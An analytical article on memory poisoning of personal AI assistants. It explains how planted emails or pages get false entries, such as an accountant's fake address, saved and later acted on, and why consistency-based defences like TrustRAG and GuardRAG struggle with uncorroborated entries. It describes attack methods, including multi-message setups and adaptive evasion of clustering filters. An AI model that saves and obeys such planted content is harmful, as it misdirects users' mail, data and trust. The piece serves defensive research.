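# Limits of cross-passage consistency checks for personal assistant memory

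## How assistants store personal facts, and how false ones get in

An assistant with memory is a chatbot or software agent that keeps notes about its user from one conversation to the next. Its language model reads its context, the text that the surrounding software supplies, and produces a reply, but retains nothing for the next conversation. The software therefore saves short statements outside the model, such as "the user is vegetarian" or "the user's accountant has such-and-such an address", and puts some of them back into the context later. The saved statements about one user form a memory store, and each one is an entry.

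A false entry in an assistant's memory does more damage than a false sentence in one chat, because the assistant keeps using it. An attacker can plant such an entry through an email, web page or document that the assistant reads, and the entry can then influence conversations the attacker never sees. Systems that answer questions from large document collections face a similar attack. Many of the defences researchers built for them are consistency checks, which accept or reject a text by comparing it with other texts or with what the model learned in training. But a memory store about one private person may contain very little to compare a new entry with.

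### Saving and fetching

OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT saves memory entries. When saved memories launched in April 2024, the model wrote them during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's 2026 account of the feature, describes a later background process that reads across many past chats, builds a description of the user and updates it over time, so that an upcoming trip becomes a past one. Memory also has more sources now. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, the user's files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Memory can therefore draw on incoming email, most of which other people wrote.

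Users rarely choose the entries themselves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 volunteers and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used histories donated by 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and put the automatic share above 95%. Both studies identified requests by trigger words like "remember" or "store", so they would count an oddly phrased request as automatic, though hardly often enough to change the overall finding. Neither study concerns attacks. The entries followed messages from the users themselves, and Dash and colleagues judged 84% of theirs to rest directly on what the user had said. Still, if assistants normally save entries without a decision by the user, nobody is normally there to notice an error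 when it is saved.

A store soon holds more than the model can usefully read at every turn, so the software selects. The usual method comes from retrieval-augmented generation, the technique of answering a question from texts fetched out of a collection. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set it out in two steps. First an encoder, itself a neural network, converts each stored text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts of similar meaning. The question goes through an encoder too, and the software scores each text $T_i$ against the question $Q$:

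$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i))$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and texts (sometimes the same encoder), and Sim is a measure of closeness, such as the cosine of the angle between the two lists, taken as vectors. The $k$ texts with the highest scores go into the context, and the model writes its answer from them. Because the score measures closeness of topic rather than truth, a false address for the accountant scores about as high as the right one.

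Memory systems typically use a small $k$. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that follows planted text through five open-source memory systems, ran A-MEM with $k = 5$, Graphiti with 10 and Mem0 with 20. Several of the systems also search by keyword or follow links between entries, but the model still receives only a few of the stored entries.

The software can check entries before they enter the store (a write-time check) and after it fetches them for a question but before the model uses them (a retrieval-time check). Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that current agents typically do not validate what the model decides to save before saving it. They also found no robust way of tracking which message, page, file or user statement an entry came from. They distinguish four routes into the store: (1) a text contains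 an outright command to remember something; (2) the system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads first) includes an instruction to keep whatever seems useful; (3) the software condenses a long conversation into memory when the context fills up; and (4) the software turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. An attacker's text can enter by any of these routes, and only the outright command looks much like an attack.

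### Entries that the model always sees

The software adds some entries to the context without searching for them. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, an earlier help page, recommended saved memories for anything the user wanted ChatGPT to keep in mind at all times. Other designs reserve part of the store, which the software copies into the context in every session, whatever the question. Letta, one of the systems in MemoryDojo, has such a part, divided into core blocks. It also keeps past conversations and an archive, and searches each separately.

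Yang and colleagues traced a Letta run in which an agent worked through a series of tasks, one per session. In the first session, they took the text that one of the agent's tools returned and appended an attacker's instruction to send a certain email. By the end of that session, Letta's own processing had written the instruction into a core block and an archival entry. Before session 20, the core block was at the head of the memory text that Letta supplied to the model, and the tracing tool linked it back to session 1. Letta takes up to five results from each search but supplies core blocks separately, outside that limit. A retrieval-time check on the fetched entries would have had the archival copy to examine if the search returned it, but the core block would have reached the model unexamined.

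The risk from this route depends on what the memory store already holds. In Yang and colleagues' runs of up to 60 sessions, which mixed four kinds of work, planted text appeared in Letta's context in 55.66% of later sessions, however long ago it was inserted, and the agent carried out the attacker's aim in about 15% of them. With the other four systems, the attacker succeeded less often as more sessions passed after the insertion. When the stores were first loaded with about 50 ordinary conversations, planted text appeared in Letta's context in 7.94% of later sessions, and the agent never acted on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memory influences what Letta promotes to a core block. An established user may therefore be harder to attack this way than a new one. However, this is one benchmark, and its planted texts were instructions. The result may not apply to false facts, since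 a changed address is less conspicuous than an order to send mail.

Dash, Ge and colleagues saw a similar difference between two agents, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Of the planted entries that got into memory, 64.70% influenced a later session in HERMES and 17.40% in OpenClaw. The paper attributes the gap to HERMES's automatic loading. This is plausible, but the agents differ in other ways, and the experiment cannot isolate the effect of loading.

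### What a document collection has that a memory store lacks

*PoisonedRAG* describes the standard attack on document collections. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes a few texts that are close enough to the question for the software to fetch and that lead the model to the false answer. Zou and colleagues placed five such texts per question among 2,681,468 clean ones, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the attacked questions from Natural Questions, a widely used question set.

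Five planted texts can compete with 2.7 million others because only the few texts fetched for a question count. Correct texts can still be the majority among those few. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that attacks of this type work only when the planted texts fetched outnumber the correct ones. The same paper also builds an attack that needs only one text per question, so this requirement makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. Outnumbering the correct texts is hard on public subjects because many people the attacker doesn't control write about them. A fact such as the name of a company's chief executive therefore appears in many passages, which are pieces of the documents in the collection. The model was also trained on many of those pages and can often state the fact without any fetched text. Facts it can state this way are its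 model knowledge.

A memory store is about one user and is meant to save him from repeating himself. The first mark of good memory that OpenAI lists is that the user can mention something once and later chats will take it into account. The stores can also be small. Dash, Wu and colleagues examined 2,050 entries from 65 people, or about 32 each (the other 15 accounts had none). Even in conversations that produced entries, only about one message in eleven led to one. It is fairly safe to infer that a contact's email address would seldom appear in more than one of 32 entries. Software also removes some repetition. Mem0, for example, can finish a save without adding an entry when the extracted fact duplicates one it already holds. The model will also have learned nothing about the accountant's address in training, unless he is famous.

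Facts that rest on a single passage are normal in a personal store and exceptional in an encyclopaedia, but this is a difference of degree. Document collections contain many obscure facts that appear in only one passage, and a system such as Letta, which saves whole interactions, can store several mentions of an address that the user needs every week.

### The GhostWriter attack

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, studied an office assistant that watches the user's inbox and calendar, saves what it processes, and sends email on the user's behalf. Their attack, GhostWriter, has two phases. In the injection phase, the attacker sends an ordinary-looking message containing a false fact or a disguised instruction, which the assistant saves to memory during its normal work. In the activation phase, the user later makes a harmless request, and the assistant retrieves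 the saved entry, which influences what it does. In the paper's example, an email gives a false new address for a colleague, and the assistant sends the user's message to the attacker.

In the threat model, the attacker can send messages but cannot access the store, the user's account or the agent's programming interface, and cannot influence what the user later asks or how the software fetches entries. Torres and colleagues distinguish insiders, such as employees, contractors and vendors, who know names and current projects, from outsiders, who have only public information. Either may want to corrupt the assistant's answers, extract private information, secretly receive a record of the user's activities, or push the assistant beyond its permitted scope. Earlier work on memory poisoning often assumed direct access to the store or the agent, which for a personal assistant would mean already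 having the user's credentials.

The experiments covered five agent designs (A-MEM, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) on four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Each agent first built a memory from a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events. The team then ran 16 attack scenarios, five times each, against agents with no defence, resetting the memory for every scenario.

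The planted content was saved to the store in about 98% of cases. The failures occurred in Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite their input before saving it and sometimes lose the attacker's text. Agents using the GPT and DeepSeek models later retrieved the planted entry about 94% of the time. Activation averaged about 60% over all designs and models. The lowest rate was 28%, for ExpeL on Llama. ExpeL treats memories as examples of past conduct, which seems to make it less likely to treat them as fact. The paper describes activation as a rate after retrieval, so the share of all attempts that succeeded may be somewhat below 60%.

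The 98% figure comes from agents that write every incoming message to memory in some form, so planting a fact in them takes little more than getting a message to them. Agents that save selectively are harder to inject. When Dash, Ge and colleagues planted fabricated facts that carried no command, OpenClaw saved 8.33% of them and HERMES saved 64.50%. Of the saved facts, 5.93% in OpenClaw and 42.12% in HERMES influenced a later session. Their tests marked most of the planted text as untrusted external data, which may have lowered these rates. Together, the two studies suggest that a planted fact's chance of success depends heavily on how freely the assistant saves, and that an assistant that reads email and saves freely is easy to attack.

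Reading the entry more carefully does not help much. Torres and colleagues ran their messages through two detectors built to spot hidden instructions. DataFilter, a specially trained model, caught none. PromptArmor, which simply asks a general model to look for an injection, caught 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that conveyed the same thing as polite information. A false address in a courteous email looks normal as text, but it could conflict with other information, which is why consistency checks look attractive. Torres and colleagues, who present their own defence, AM-Sentry, are doubtful. They argue that checks based on consensus among memories do not apply to stores of facts, which contain no lines of reasoning to compare, but they did not test such a check.

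### The accountant's new address

For example, an attacker emails the user to say that the user's accountant has a new address, which is actually the attacker's own. The assistant reads the email and saves the address. Some weeks later, the user asks the assistant to send the accountant this year's tax papers, and the assistant fetches five entries for the request, as A-MEM would. The entries fetched alongside the false address depend on the store's history, and three versions of that history cover the interesting cases.

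| Store | Earlier records of the true address | The five fetched entries |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | The planted entry and four on other matters |
| B | One, which the user stated in a chat | The planted entry, one true record, three on other matters |
| C | Three: the user's statement, a letter from the accountant, and a calendar invitation from the accountant's office | The planted entry, three true records, one on another matter |

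The table assumes that the search finds every entry with an address for the accountant. The three true records in store C are corroborating copies, meaning entries that state the same fact and come from independent origins. If a store always loads contact details, the false address could reach the model in addition to the five, as the Letta instruction did.

Accountants do change their addresses, and if the announcement had been genuine, each of the three stores would contain the same kinds of entry in the same numbers, with the older records merely out of date. A check that blocks every change would stop the attacker but also reject the accountant's real new address. A useful check therefore has to distinguish genuine changes from false ones, or at least detect when it cannot.

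Four consistency checks might catch the planted entry. Grouping sorts the fetched entries by similarity and discards a cluster that is suspiciously alike, on the assumption that one attacker's texts resemble each other. Voting has the model answer separately from each entry, or each small set of entries, and keeps the answer with the most support. Comparison with model knowledge checks the fetched text against the answer the model would give without it. A contradiction check tests whether a new entry conflicts with one already stored, and it can run when the entry is written as well as when it is retrieved.

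## What can be inferred about an entry that nothing else mentions

All four checks compare an entry with something else, and store A has nothing to compare it with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows what a check would need to detect to be useful here.

### The odds that an attacker planted an entry

Call an entry honest if no attacker had a hand in it, even if it is mistaken or out of date. Let $E$ be everything that a check observes about an entry. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

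$$\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid E)}{P(\text{honest}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{planted})}{P(E\mid \text{honest})}$$

The left side is the odds after the check. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds (the odds before the check), and the second is the likelihood ratio. An observation that is ten times as common among planted entries as among honest ones multiplies the odds by ten, and one that is equally common among both does not change them.

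What a check observes has two parts: the entry's own text, $t$, and the material it compares the text with, $s$, such as other entries or the model's own answer. The likelihood ratio splits in the same way:

$$\frac{P(E\mid \text{planted})}{P(E\mid \text{honest})} = \frac{P(t\mid \text{planted})}{P(t\mid \text{honest})}\times\frac{P(s\mid t,\text{planted})}{P(s\mid t,\text{honest})}$$

Detectors that look for suspicious wording work on the first factor, and the four consistency checks work mainly on the second. None of them changes the prior odds, which depend on how much text from strangers the assistant reads and how readily it saves that text.

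| Check | What it observes | It raises the odds of planting if | In store A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | How alike the fetched entries are | Attackers' texts resemble each other more than honest ones do | One entry on the subject, so no cluster |
| Voting | How many entries support each answer | False answers usually have less support than true ones | One vote, for the false address |
| Comparison with model knowledge | The model's answer without the entry | The model tends to know the true answer | No answer to compare |
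| Contradiction check | Whether an older entry conflicts | Planted entries conflict more often than honest ones | No older entry |

### When the ratio is 1

Suppose that a planted entry reads just like an honest one, so the first factor is 1. Suppose also that nothing in the store or the model's knowledge bears on the fact, and that this is equally likely for planted and honest entries. Then the second factor is also 1, and the odds after the check equal the prior odds.

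It follows that no rule can do better by using the same observations more cleverly. Let a rule reject an entry with probability $r(E)$, which allows for rules that involve chance. Then:

$$P(\text{reject}\mid\text{planted})=\sum_E r(E)\,P(E\mid\text{planted})=\sum_E r(E)\,P(E\mid\text{honest})=P(\text{reject}\mid\text{honest})$$

A designer can make the rule stricter or more lenient, but the two rejection rates always move together.

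Real cases are rarely so exact. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, give a more general bound for filters that screen documents before they enter a collection. The share of planted documents that such a filter catches, minus the share of honest ones it wrongly flags, cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two kinds of input. This distance is the most that the probability of any set of observations can differ between the two kinds. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. A filter can therefore catch 80% of planted documents while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones only if the distance is at least 0.79. *SMSR* (2026) proves a similar worst-case result for filters that judge fetched entries by their content alone.

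The bound is an old fact about statistical tests, but it is harder to establish how large the distance is in practice. Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of attack batches and honest ones. It separated the attacks perfectly from the collection's ordinary content. But when the honest batches were uploads on niche topics, placed where an attack would also have to be, it did no better than chance. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest uploads overall, it flagged 4.2% of the attacks and 3.8% of these niche uploads. The measured ratio therefore depends heavily on which honest texts the tester picks. A false change of address should be compared with real messages about changed addresses rather than with average email.

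### Store A with numbers

If 1 in 200 of the entries that nothing else mentions is planted, the prior odds are 1 to 199. The 1 in 200 figure is invented, and no study cited here measures the real one. With a likelihood ratio of 1, the accountant's new address has a 0.5% chance of being false both before and after the check.

Among 2,000 such entries, 10 would be planted. A rule that rejects every entry without a corroborating copy stops all 10 but also loses the 1,990 genuine ones. A rule that rejects a tenth of them stops, on average, one planted entry and loses 199 genuine ones. Under either rule, about 1 in 200 rejected entries is planted, the same proportion as among all 2,000.

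If the odds that an entry was planted are 1 to 199, rejecting everything is still better than accepting everything when a planted entry does more than 199 times as much harm as the loss of an honest one. Sending tax papers to a thief might do that much harm, but a wrong note about the user's diet would not. An assistant could therefore reasonably treat addresses more strictly than diets, but it still couldn't tell which addresses were false.

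Even when a check flags an entry, the flag may be only weak evidence that the entry was planted. *MAFIA* (2026) ran an existing consistency checker, A-MemGuard, on the memory of medical-record agents. The checker flagged 72–81% of the planted records that the software retrieved, but also 41–48% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is below 2, so in store A a flag would raise the chance that an entry was planted from 1 in 200 to at most about 1 in 100.

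### Why a lack of support means more in an encyclopaedia

The limiting case depends on the assumption that planted and honest entries are equally likely to go unmentioned by other entries. This is roughly true of personal memory but not of a large collection on public subjects.

Suppose a planted claim never has independent support, and a share $u$ of honest claims also lacks it. The likelihood ratio in favor of planting, for a claim without support, is then $1/u$. If 95% of true claims about public figures appear in some other passage, $u$ is 0.05 and the ratio is 20. Prior odds of 1 to 199 that the claim was planted become about 1 to 10, which is enough to warrant suspicion. If 90% of the honest facts in a personal store appear only once, $u$ is 0.9 and the ratio is about 1.1, which leaves the odds almost unchanged. These percentages are again invented, but the ratio is lower for a personal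 store because it seldom records a fact twice.

### How much planted text gives away

The other assumption was that planted text reads like honest text. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that defences which look for unusual entries rely on planted text standing out, and that an attacker can make a forgery look ordinary or plant enough similar ones to make it the norm.

Some attacks can be detected from the text of the planted entry alone. Pathak and Sharma tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The filter flagged every planted document that software had built token by token to match a question, but none when the same attack used fluent sentences. The fluent documents had a median perplexity of 33, slightly lower than the 41 of the collection's own text. *MEMSAD* (2026) had a language model read planted passages, and the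 model caught every one because they contained phrases such as "override all safety checks". The paper predicts that a paraphrase in innocuous language would get past such a reader.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested whether Aegis, a memory system that screens text in four stages before saving it, would reject plain false statements. For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories, a model wrote three short exchanges that asserted a wrong answer. In one, the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. Aegis accepted all 360 false exchanges, and the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. On separate tests, its full pipeline had caught 83% of instructions hidden in tool outputs. Karunanidhi's company makes Aegis, so the result counts against its own product. The stores also contained the true answers, so the experiment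 tested screening by wording alone, not what can be inferred about an entry that nothing else mentions. Karunanidhi argues that no screen of this kind could do better, because it would need to know the answer already, which would make the memory unnecessary.

The argument holds for a number of playlists, but it doesn't cover every false entry. MPBench, the benchmark in a June 2026 systematic study by Dash, Ge and colleagues, contains 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless cases. An attack is strong-signal if its text contains a recognisable pattern, such as a command to remember something. Weak-signal attacks have no such pattern and enter memory because they look worth keeping. Examples include fabricated facts, invented records of past successful tasks, and rigged workflows that the agent turns into a reusable procedure.

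OpenClaw and HERMES, the two agents compared earlier, often saved weak-signal attacks. OpenClaw saved 31.67% of the invented task records and HERMES saved 73.33%, and the saved records influenced 11.72% and 35.45% of later sessions respectively. HERMES saved fabricated facts more often than outright commands (42.67%), while OpenClaw saved commands more often. Both agents ran on a single model, and the rates could be quite different with another.

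Dash, Ge and colleagues also ran four detectors of hidden instructions on the benchmark. Dividing the share of weak-signal attacks that each detector flagged by the share of harmless cases it flagged gives the likelihood ratio for a flag:

| Detector | Strong-signal attacks flagged | Weak-signal attacks flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Ratio for weak-signal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% | 56 |
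| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% | 0.2 |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% | 0.6 |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% | 42.5 |

All four tools did worse on weak-signal attacks, and DataFilter and CommandSans flagged harmless text more often than they flagged these attacks. But the paper goes too far in calling weak-signal attacks indistinguishable from legitimate content, since PromptArmor's figures imply a total variation distance of at least 0.415 between the two. If the prior chance that an entry was planted is 1 in 200, a flag from PromptArmor would raise it to about 18%. The absence of a flag would lower it only to about 1 in 340, so entries that pass remain nearly as doubtful as before.

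These ratios are probably too favourable for a case like the accountant's address. The harmless cases include texts with nothing worth saving, which are easier to tell from attacks than honest facts. The same model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the attacks and served as PromptArmor's judge, which may have affected the result in either direction. PIGuard's ratio also depends on a very low false alarm rate. After retraining on memory attacks, PIGuard flagged 46.66% of the weak-signal attacks, but its false alarm rate rose to 5.33% and the ratio fell to about 9. PromptArmor also did far worse on the politely worded GhostWriter messages.

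Part of the gap may come from what the planted texts claim. One MPBench example states that re-entering WiFi credentials at an outside website is standard procedure. Another, in an email, states that the user wants all authentication steps skipped. Neither is worded as a command, but the first is implausible and the second is an instruction phrased as a fact. A check can examine what each entry would permit if the assistant believed it, since few genuine entries would turn off a login step. This does not help with the accountant example, because a genuine change of address redirects the user's mail just as a false one does.

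A check can also miss differences that are present in the text. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a model rated how far each of 151 candidate entries could be trusted. It accepted 82 and gave them all the top score, although 54 of them were malicious and contained visible instructions. Among the accepted entries, the score had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it could not help identify the malicious ones, because the model had missed the evidence in their text.

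### A preference that no stored entry contradicts

Companies already try to plant entries in assistants' memories for advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind in links from email traffic. They came from 31 companies, all legitimate businesses, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Microsoft does not report how often the prompts worked, only that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The report therefore shows that companies attempt this attack, but it does not give the prior odds that an entry was planted.

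The prompts are easy to recognise because all of them contained wording such as "remember" or "in future conversations", and Microsoft suggests that security teams search links for those words. The saved entry can look quite different. In Microsoft's demonstration with a fictional site, the assistant's memory afterwards listed the site as a trusted source, as it might if the user really did trust the site. Training gives the model no information about the user's preferences, and a store would rarely contain an entry that contradicts this one. Such an entry is close to the limiting case, although the original message was not. A write-time check that reads the message can use evidence that is no longer available to a retrieval-time check on the entry.

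Microsoft advises users to delete memories they do not remember creating. This is weak evidence too, because users rarely request entries themselves.

The model's internal state while it reads the message may hold further evidence. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studied documents that cause an assistant to save fabricated facts about its user. It reports that probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, separated attacked cases from clean ones with scores of 0.93 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the probes may well have detected the document's attempt to trigger a save rather than the falsehood, so they might not flag an ordinary email with a wrong address.

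### Facts that touch other facts

Store A has no other record of the accountant's email address, but its other entries may still provide evidence about it. One might name the firm he works for, which may have its own web domain. If 60% of false new addresses and 20% of genuine ones lie outside the firm's known domain (invented figures), an address outside it has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the chance that the entry was planted rises from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 67. That might be enough to justify asking the user about the address before the tax papers go out, but hardly enough to reject the entry.

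Personal facts are often linked, so two entries can conflict even if neither mentions the other. *STALE* (2026), which studies how assistants handle outdated memories, gives the example of a user who said he lived in Seattle and later mentioned setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland, which implies that he moved. A change in one fact can also undo another, as when a new employer makes an old office address useless. A check that compares only entries about the same fact would miss both conflicts. However, these conflicts come from honest changes in the user's life, so an indirect conflict is evidence that an entry was planted only to the extent that attackers cause such conflicts more often than ordinary life does.

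An attacker can also supply the related entries himself. *MemPoison* (2026) describes a three-message attack. The first message mentions that the user's team has two deployment environments (places where its software runs), the second says that the new one is faster, and the third gives the new one's web address, which belongs to the attacker. Each message looks harmless alone, and when the third arrives, the store already contains two entries that fit it. Similarly, an attacker could send an email announcing that the accountant's firm is changing its mail system, then send the one with the false address a week later. The second email would then look more credible than it does in store A.

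## Grouping similar entries to find planted ones

Grouping checks treat a group of very similar texts as a sign of planting. This sign is reliable only if planted texts form such groups more often than honest ones do. Researchers designed these checks for document collections, where attackers usually plant several passages for each question they target.

### How K-means forms groups

Grouping starts from the embeddings that the search step already uses. One can picture them as points in a space with several hundred dimensions. K-means is a standard algorithm that divides such points into a number of groups, $K$, which the designer chooses beforehand. It begins with $K$ provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points,

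$$\mu_i=\frac{1}{|c_i|}\sum_{x\in c_i}x$$

where $c_i$ is the set of points in group $i$, and assigns the points again. The algorithm repeats these two steps until no point changes group. The final centres are the groups' centroids.

K-means always returns $K$ groups, even if the points have no natural grouping. With $K=2$, it would split five notes about a diet, a flight, a dentist, a birthday and a parking space into two groups. A check that uses K-means therefore also needs to test whether the entries in a group are similar enough to be suspicious.

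### TrustRAG's first stage

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses K-means to divide the passages fetched for a question, normally five, into two groups. It treats a dense group as a sign of an attack and discards it, using a threshold of 0.85 for the cosine similarity between embeddings. To protect clean passages, it also measures how many words the members of a group share, with a threshold of 0.25. If a group contains one planted passage and some clean ones, its members share few words, and TrustRAG keeps the whole group.

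The word measure is ROUGE-L, which researchers developed for judging summaries. It uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the usual score is $2L/(m+n)$. For example, "The accountant's email address is X" has six words and "The accountant's email address is now Y" has seven. They share five in order, so the score is 10/13, or about 0.77.

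Planted passages score high on both measures because of how attackers write them. In the PoisonedRAG attack, a language model writes all the texts for a question to support the same false answer, so they differ mainly because of randomness in the model's output. The attacker also makes each text resemble the question so that the search will find it. Two texts that are both very close to the question must also be close to each other. If each has a cosine of 0.95 with the question, each lies about 18 degrees from it, so the two are at most about 36 degrees apart and their cosine is at least 0.80. Clean passages aren't written to resemble the question, and they usually come from different writers.

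Zhou and colleagues measured how well the stage finds planted passages on three question sets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO), with three encoders each. Their F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of discarded passages that were planted with the share of planted passages that were discarded. The ranges below cover all nine combinations.

| Planted, out of five | F1 | Clean passages kept | F1 without the word-overlap step | Clean passages kept without it |
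|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 66.8–87.6% | – | 47.8–52.6% |
| 1 | 2.4–9.7 | 66.0–86.3% | 16.5–35.8 | 44.3–55.8% |
| 2 | 66.8–90.2 | 69.3–91.0% | 48.1–79.9 | 53.7–80.7% |
| 3 | 77.8–96.9 | 73.0–93.0% | 63.4–86.7 | 58.5–83.0% |
| 4 | 83.0–95.6 | 84.0–92.0% | 73.2–87.4 | 74.0–94.0% |
| 5 | 94.2–99.6 | – | 52.0–94.9 | – |

The stage works well with two or more planted passages but finds almost nothing with one. The near-perfect scores with five planted passages imply that TrustRAG can discard both groups, since removing only one would leave planted text behind. Removing the word-overlap step raises F1 in the one-passage case, but only to about chance. Discarding half of the five passages at random would give an F1 of about 29 and would also lose half of the clean ones.

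If Zhou and colleagues pooled their counts over all questions, the stage discarded only 2–9% of lone planted passages but 14–34% of clean ones. In every combination, it was more likely to remove a clean passage than the planted one. Clean passages can resemble each other, while a lone planted passage has no other planted passage to resemble. In this setting, being discarded is therefore weak evidence that a passage is clean.

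This affects the answers too. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage alone cut the attack success rate from 93% to 2% with two planted passages, but only from 73% to 50% with one. Zhou and colleagues explain that the first stage deliberately lets a single planted passage through to avoid losing clean text, and relies on a second stage that uses model knowledge to catch it. Since no model learned the accountant's address in training, the second stage would help little with that entry.

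### Other rules that drop the tightest group

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep more of the clean text. It groups the collection before any search and flags passages too close to their group's centroid. A language model then extracts the people and things each passage mentions, the relations between them and the passage's purpose, and compares these with the same information from ten documents the team checked by hand. SeCon-RAG removes a passage only if both filters flag it.

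A later step judges the remaining passages against the question, each other and model knowledge, and it seems to prevent more attacks than the two filters do. In one test on HotpotQA with the heaviest poisoning, the attack success rate was 8% for the whole system, 25% without the filters and 56% without the later step.

Taken literally, the centroid rule also flags any text that is alone in its group, such as a fact that appears only once, because the text is its own centroid and so has a similarity of 1 to it. The decision then depends on the comparison with checked documents. For personal memory, somebody would have to supply checked entries about the user, and a false address has the same structure as a true one (a person, a relation and an address).

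Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, give the best evidence that planted passages cluster. They examined 900 attacked questions across three attacks and three question sets. In 896 cases the planted passages were closer to each other, on average, than to the honest ones, and in 862 the clustering algorithm put all the fetched planted passages into one group. But the attacks supplied up to five planted passages per question, so the results show that coordinated passages cluster and don't apply to a lone one.

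GuardRAG, a defence from October 2026, works in these steps:

1. It fetches ten passages instead of five and, where two are nearly identical (a cosine of at least 0.98), keeps only the one that ranked higher in the search.
2. It finds each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and places a threshold in the middle of the largest gap between them. A cap of about 0.70 applies. If the threshold would exceed it, GuardRAG forms no groups.
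3. It starts with every passage in a group of its own and keeps merging the two closest groups until the distance between groups exceeds the threshold.
4. It gives each group of three or more a suspicion score, which is higher for groups that are large, compact and close to the question, and discards the group with the highest score. If no group has three members, GuardRAG keeps everything.

In the main test, against five planted passages of the basic PoisonedRAG kind, GuardRAG removed 95–100% of them and 3–10% of the honest passages. A planted passage was thus about 10 to 33 times as likely to be removed as an honest one, depending on the question set. Jiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defence, wrote 15 candidate passages and chose the five that were least similar by GuardRAG's measure but would still be fetched. GuardRAG then removed only 72% of the planted passages,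 and the attack succeeded 23% of the time, against 77% with no defence. When the attacker instead split the five into groups of three and two, the attack succeeded 6% of the time; a group of three is still large enough for GuardRAG to discard.

Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the signal may be too weak when only a few planted passages are retrieved. They also found that GuardRAG can discard legitimate passages because they agree. When they added paraphrases of correct passages without planting any passages, GuardRAG discarded 35.6% of the legitimate text and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. If legitimate passages are this similar, the likelihood ratio is below 3 even when the check catches every planted passage.

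One of their cases shows how this happens. The question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages named Montgomery County, and four genuine ones correctly named Lehigh County. All nine were about the same small town, so they formed a single group, which GuardRAG discarded, leaving only an apartment listing. The model still answered correctly, presumably because it had learned the answer in training, but it could not have answered a question about the accountant's address that way.

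### Keeping the majority instead

Two other defences published in August and September 2026 use the opposite rule. They treat agreement among the fetched passages as a sign that those passages are genuine, and they discard the outliers.

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, fetch 50 passages and embed them again with a different encoder from the one used for the search. They run K-means with three groups and keep only the majority group, or all 50 passages if there is no clear majority. The team found in its own tests that the choice of encoder wasn't what made the difference, although the second encoder was meant to help because attackers tune their text to the first. Another filter then removes passages whose opening words repeat the question. With both filters, the attack success rate fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4%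 on MS-MARCO. These figures don't separate the effect of the grouping from that of the other filter. The attacker also planted only five passages per question, so at most a tenth of the 50 were planted and the majority was nearly certain to be genuine.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage changes an encoder's internal activations instead of comparing the passages directly. The encoder reads the question alone and then with each passage, and the software records the shift. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the adjusted shifts. Unlike an average, this point stays near the majority as long as fewer than half of the shifts are corrupt. RAGSentinel ranks the passages by their distance from the median and from their nearest neighbours,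 and passes on at most half of them, rounded up.

RAGSentinel can catch a lone planted passage, which TrustRAG's first stage cannot. Quan and colleagues report that when one passage in ten was planted, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 3–11% of the time with RAGSentinel, compared with 32–61% with no defence. The success rate stayed below 14% with two planted passages, but with four or five the attacker's answer was more common than the correct one.

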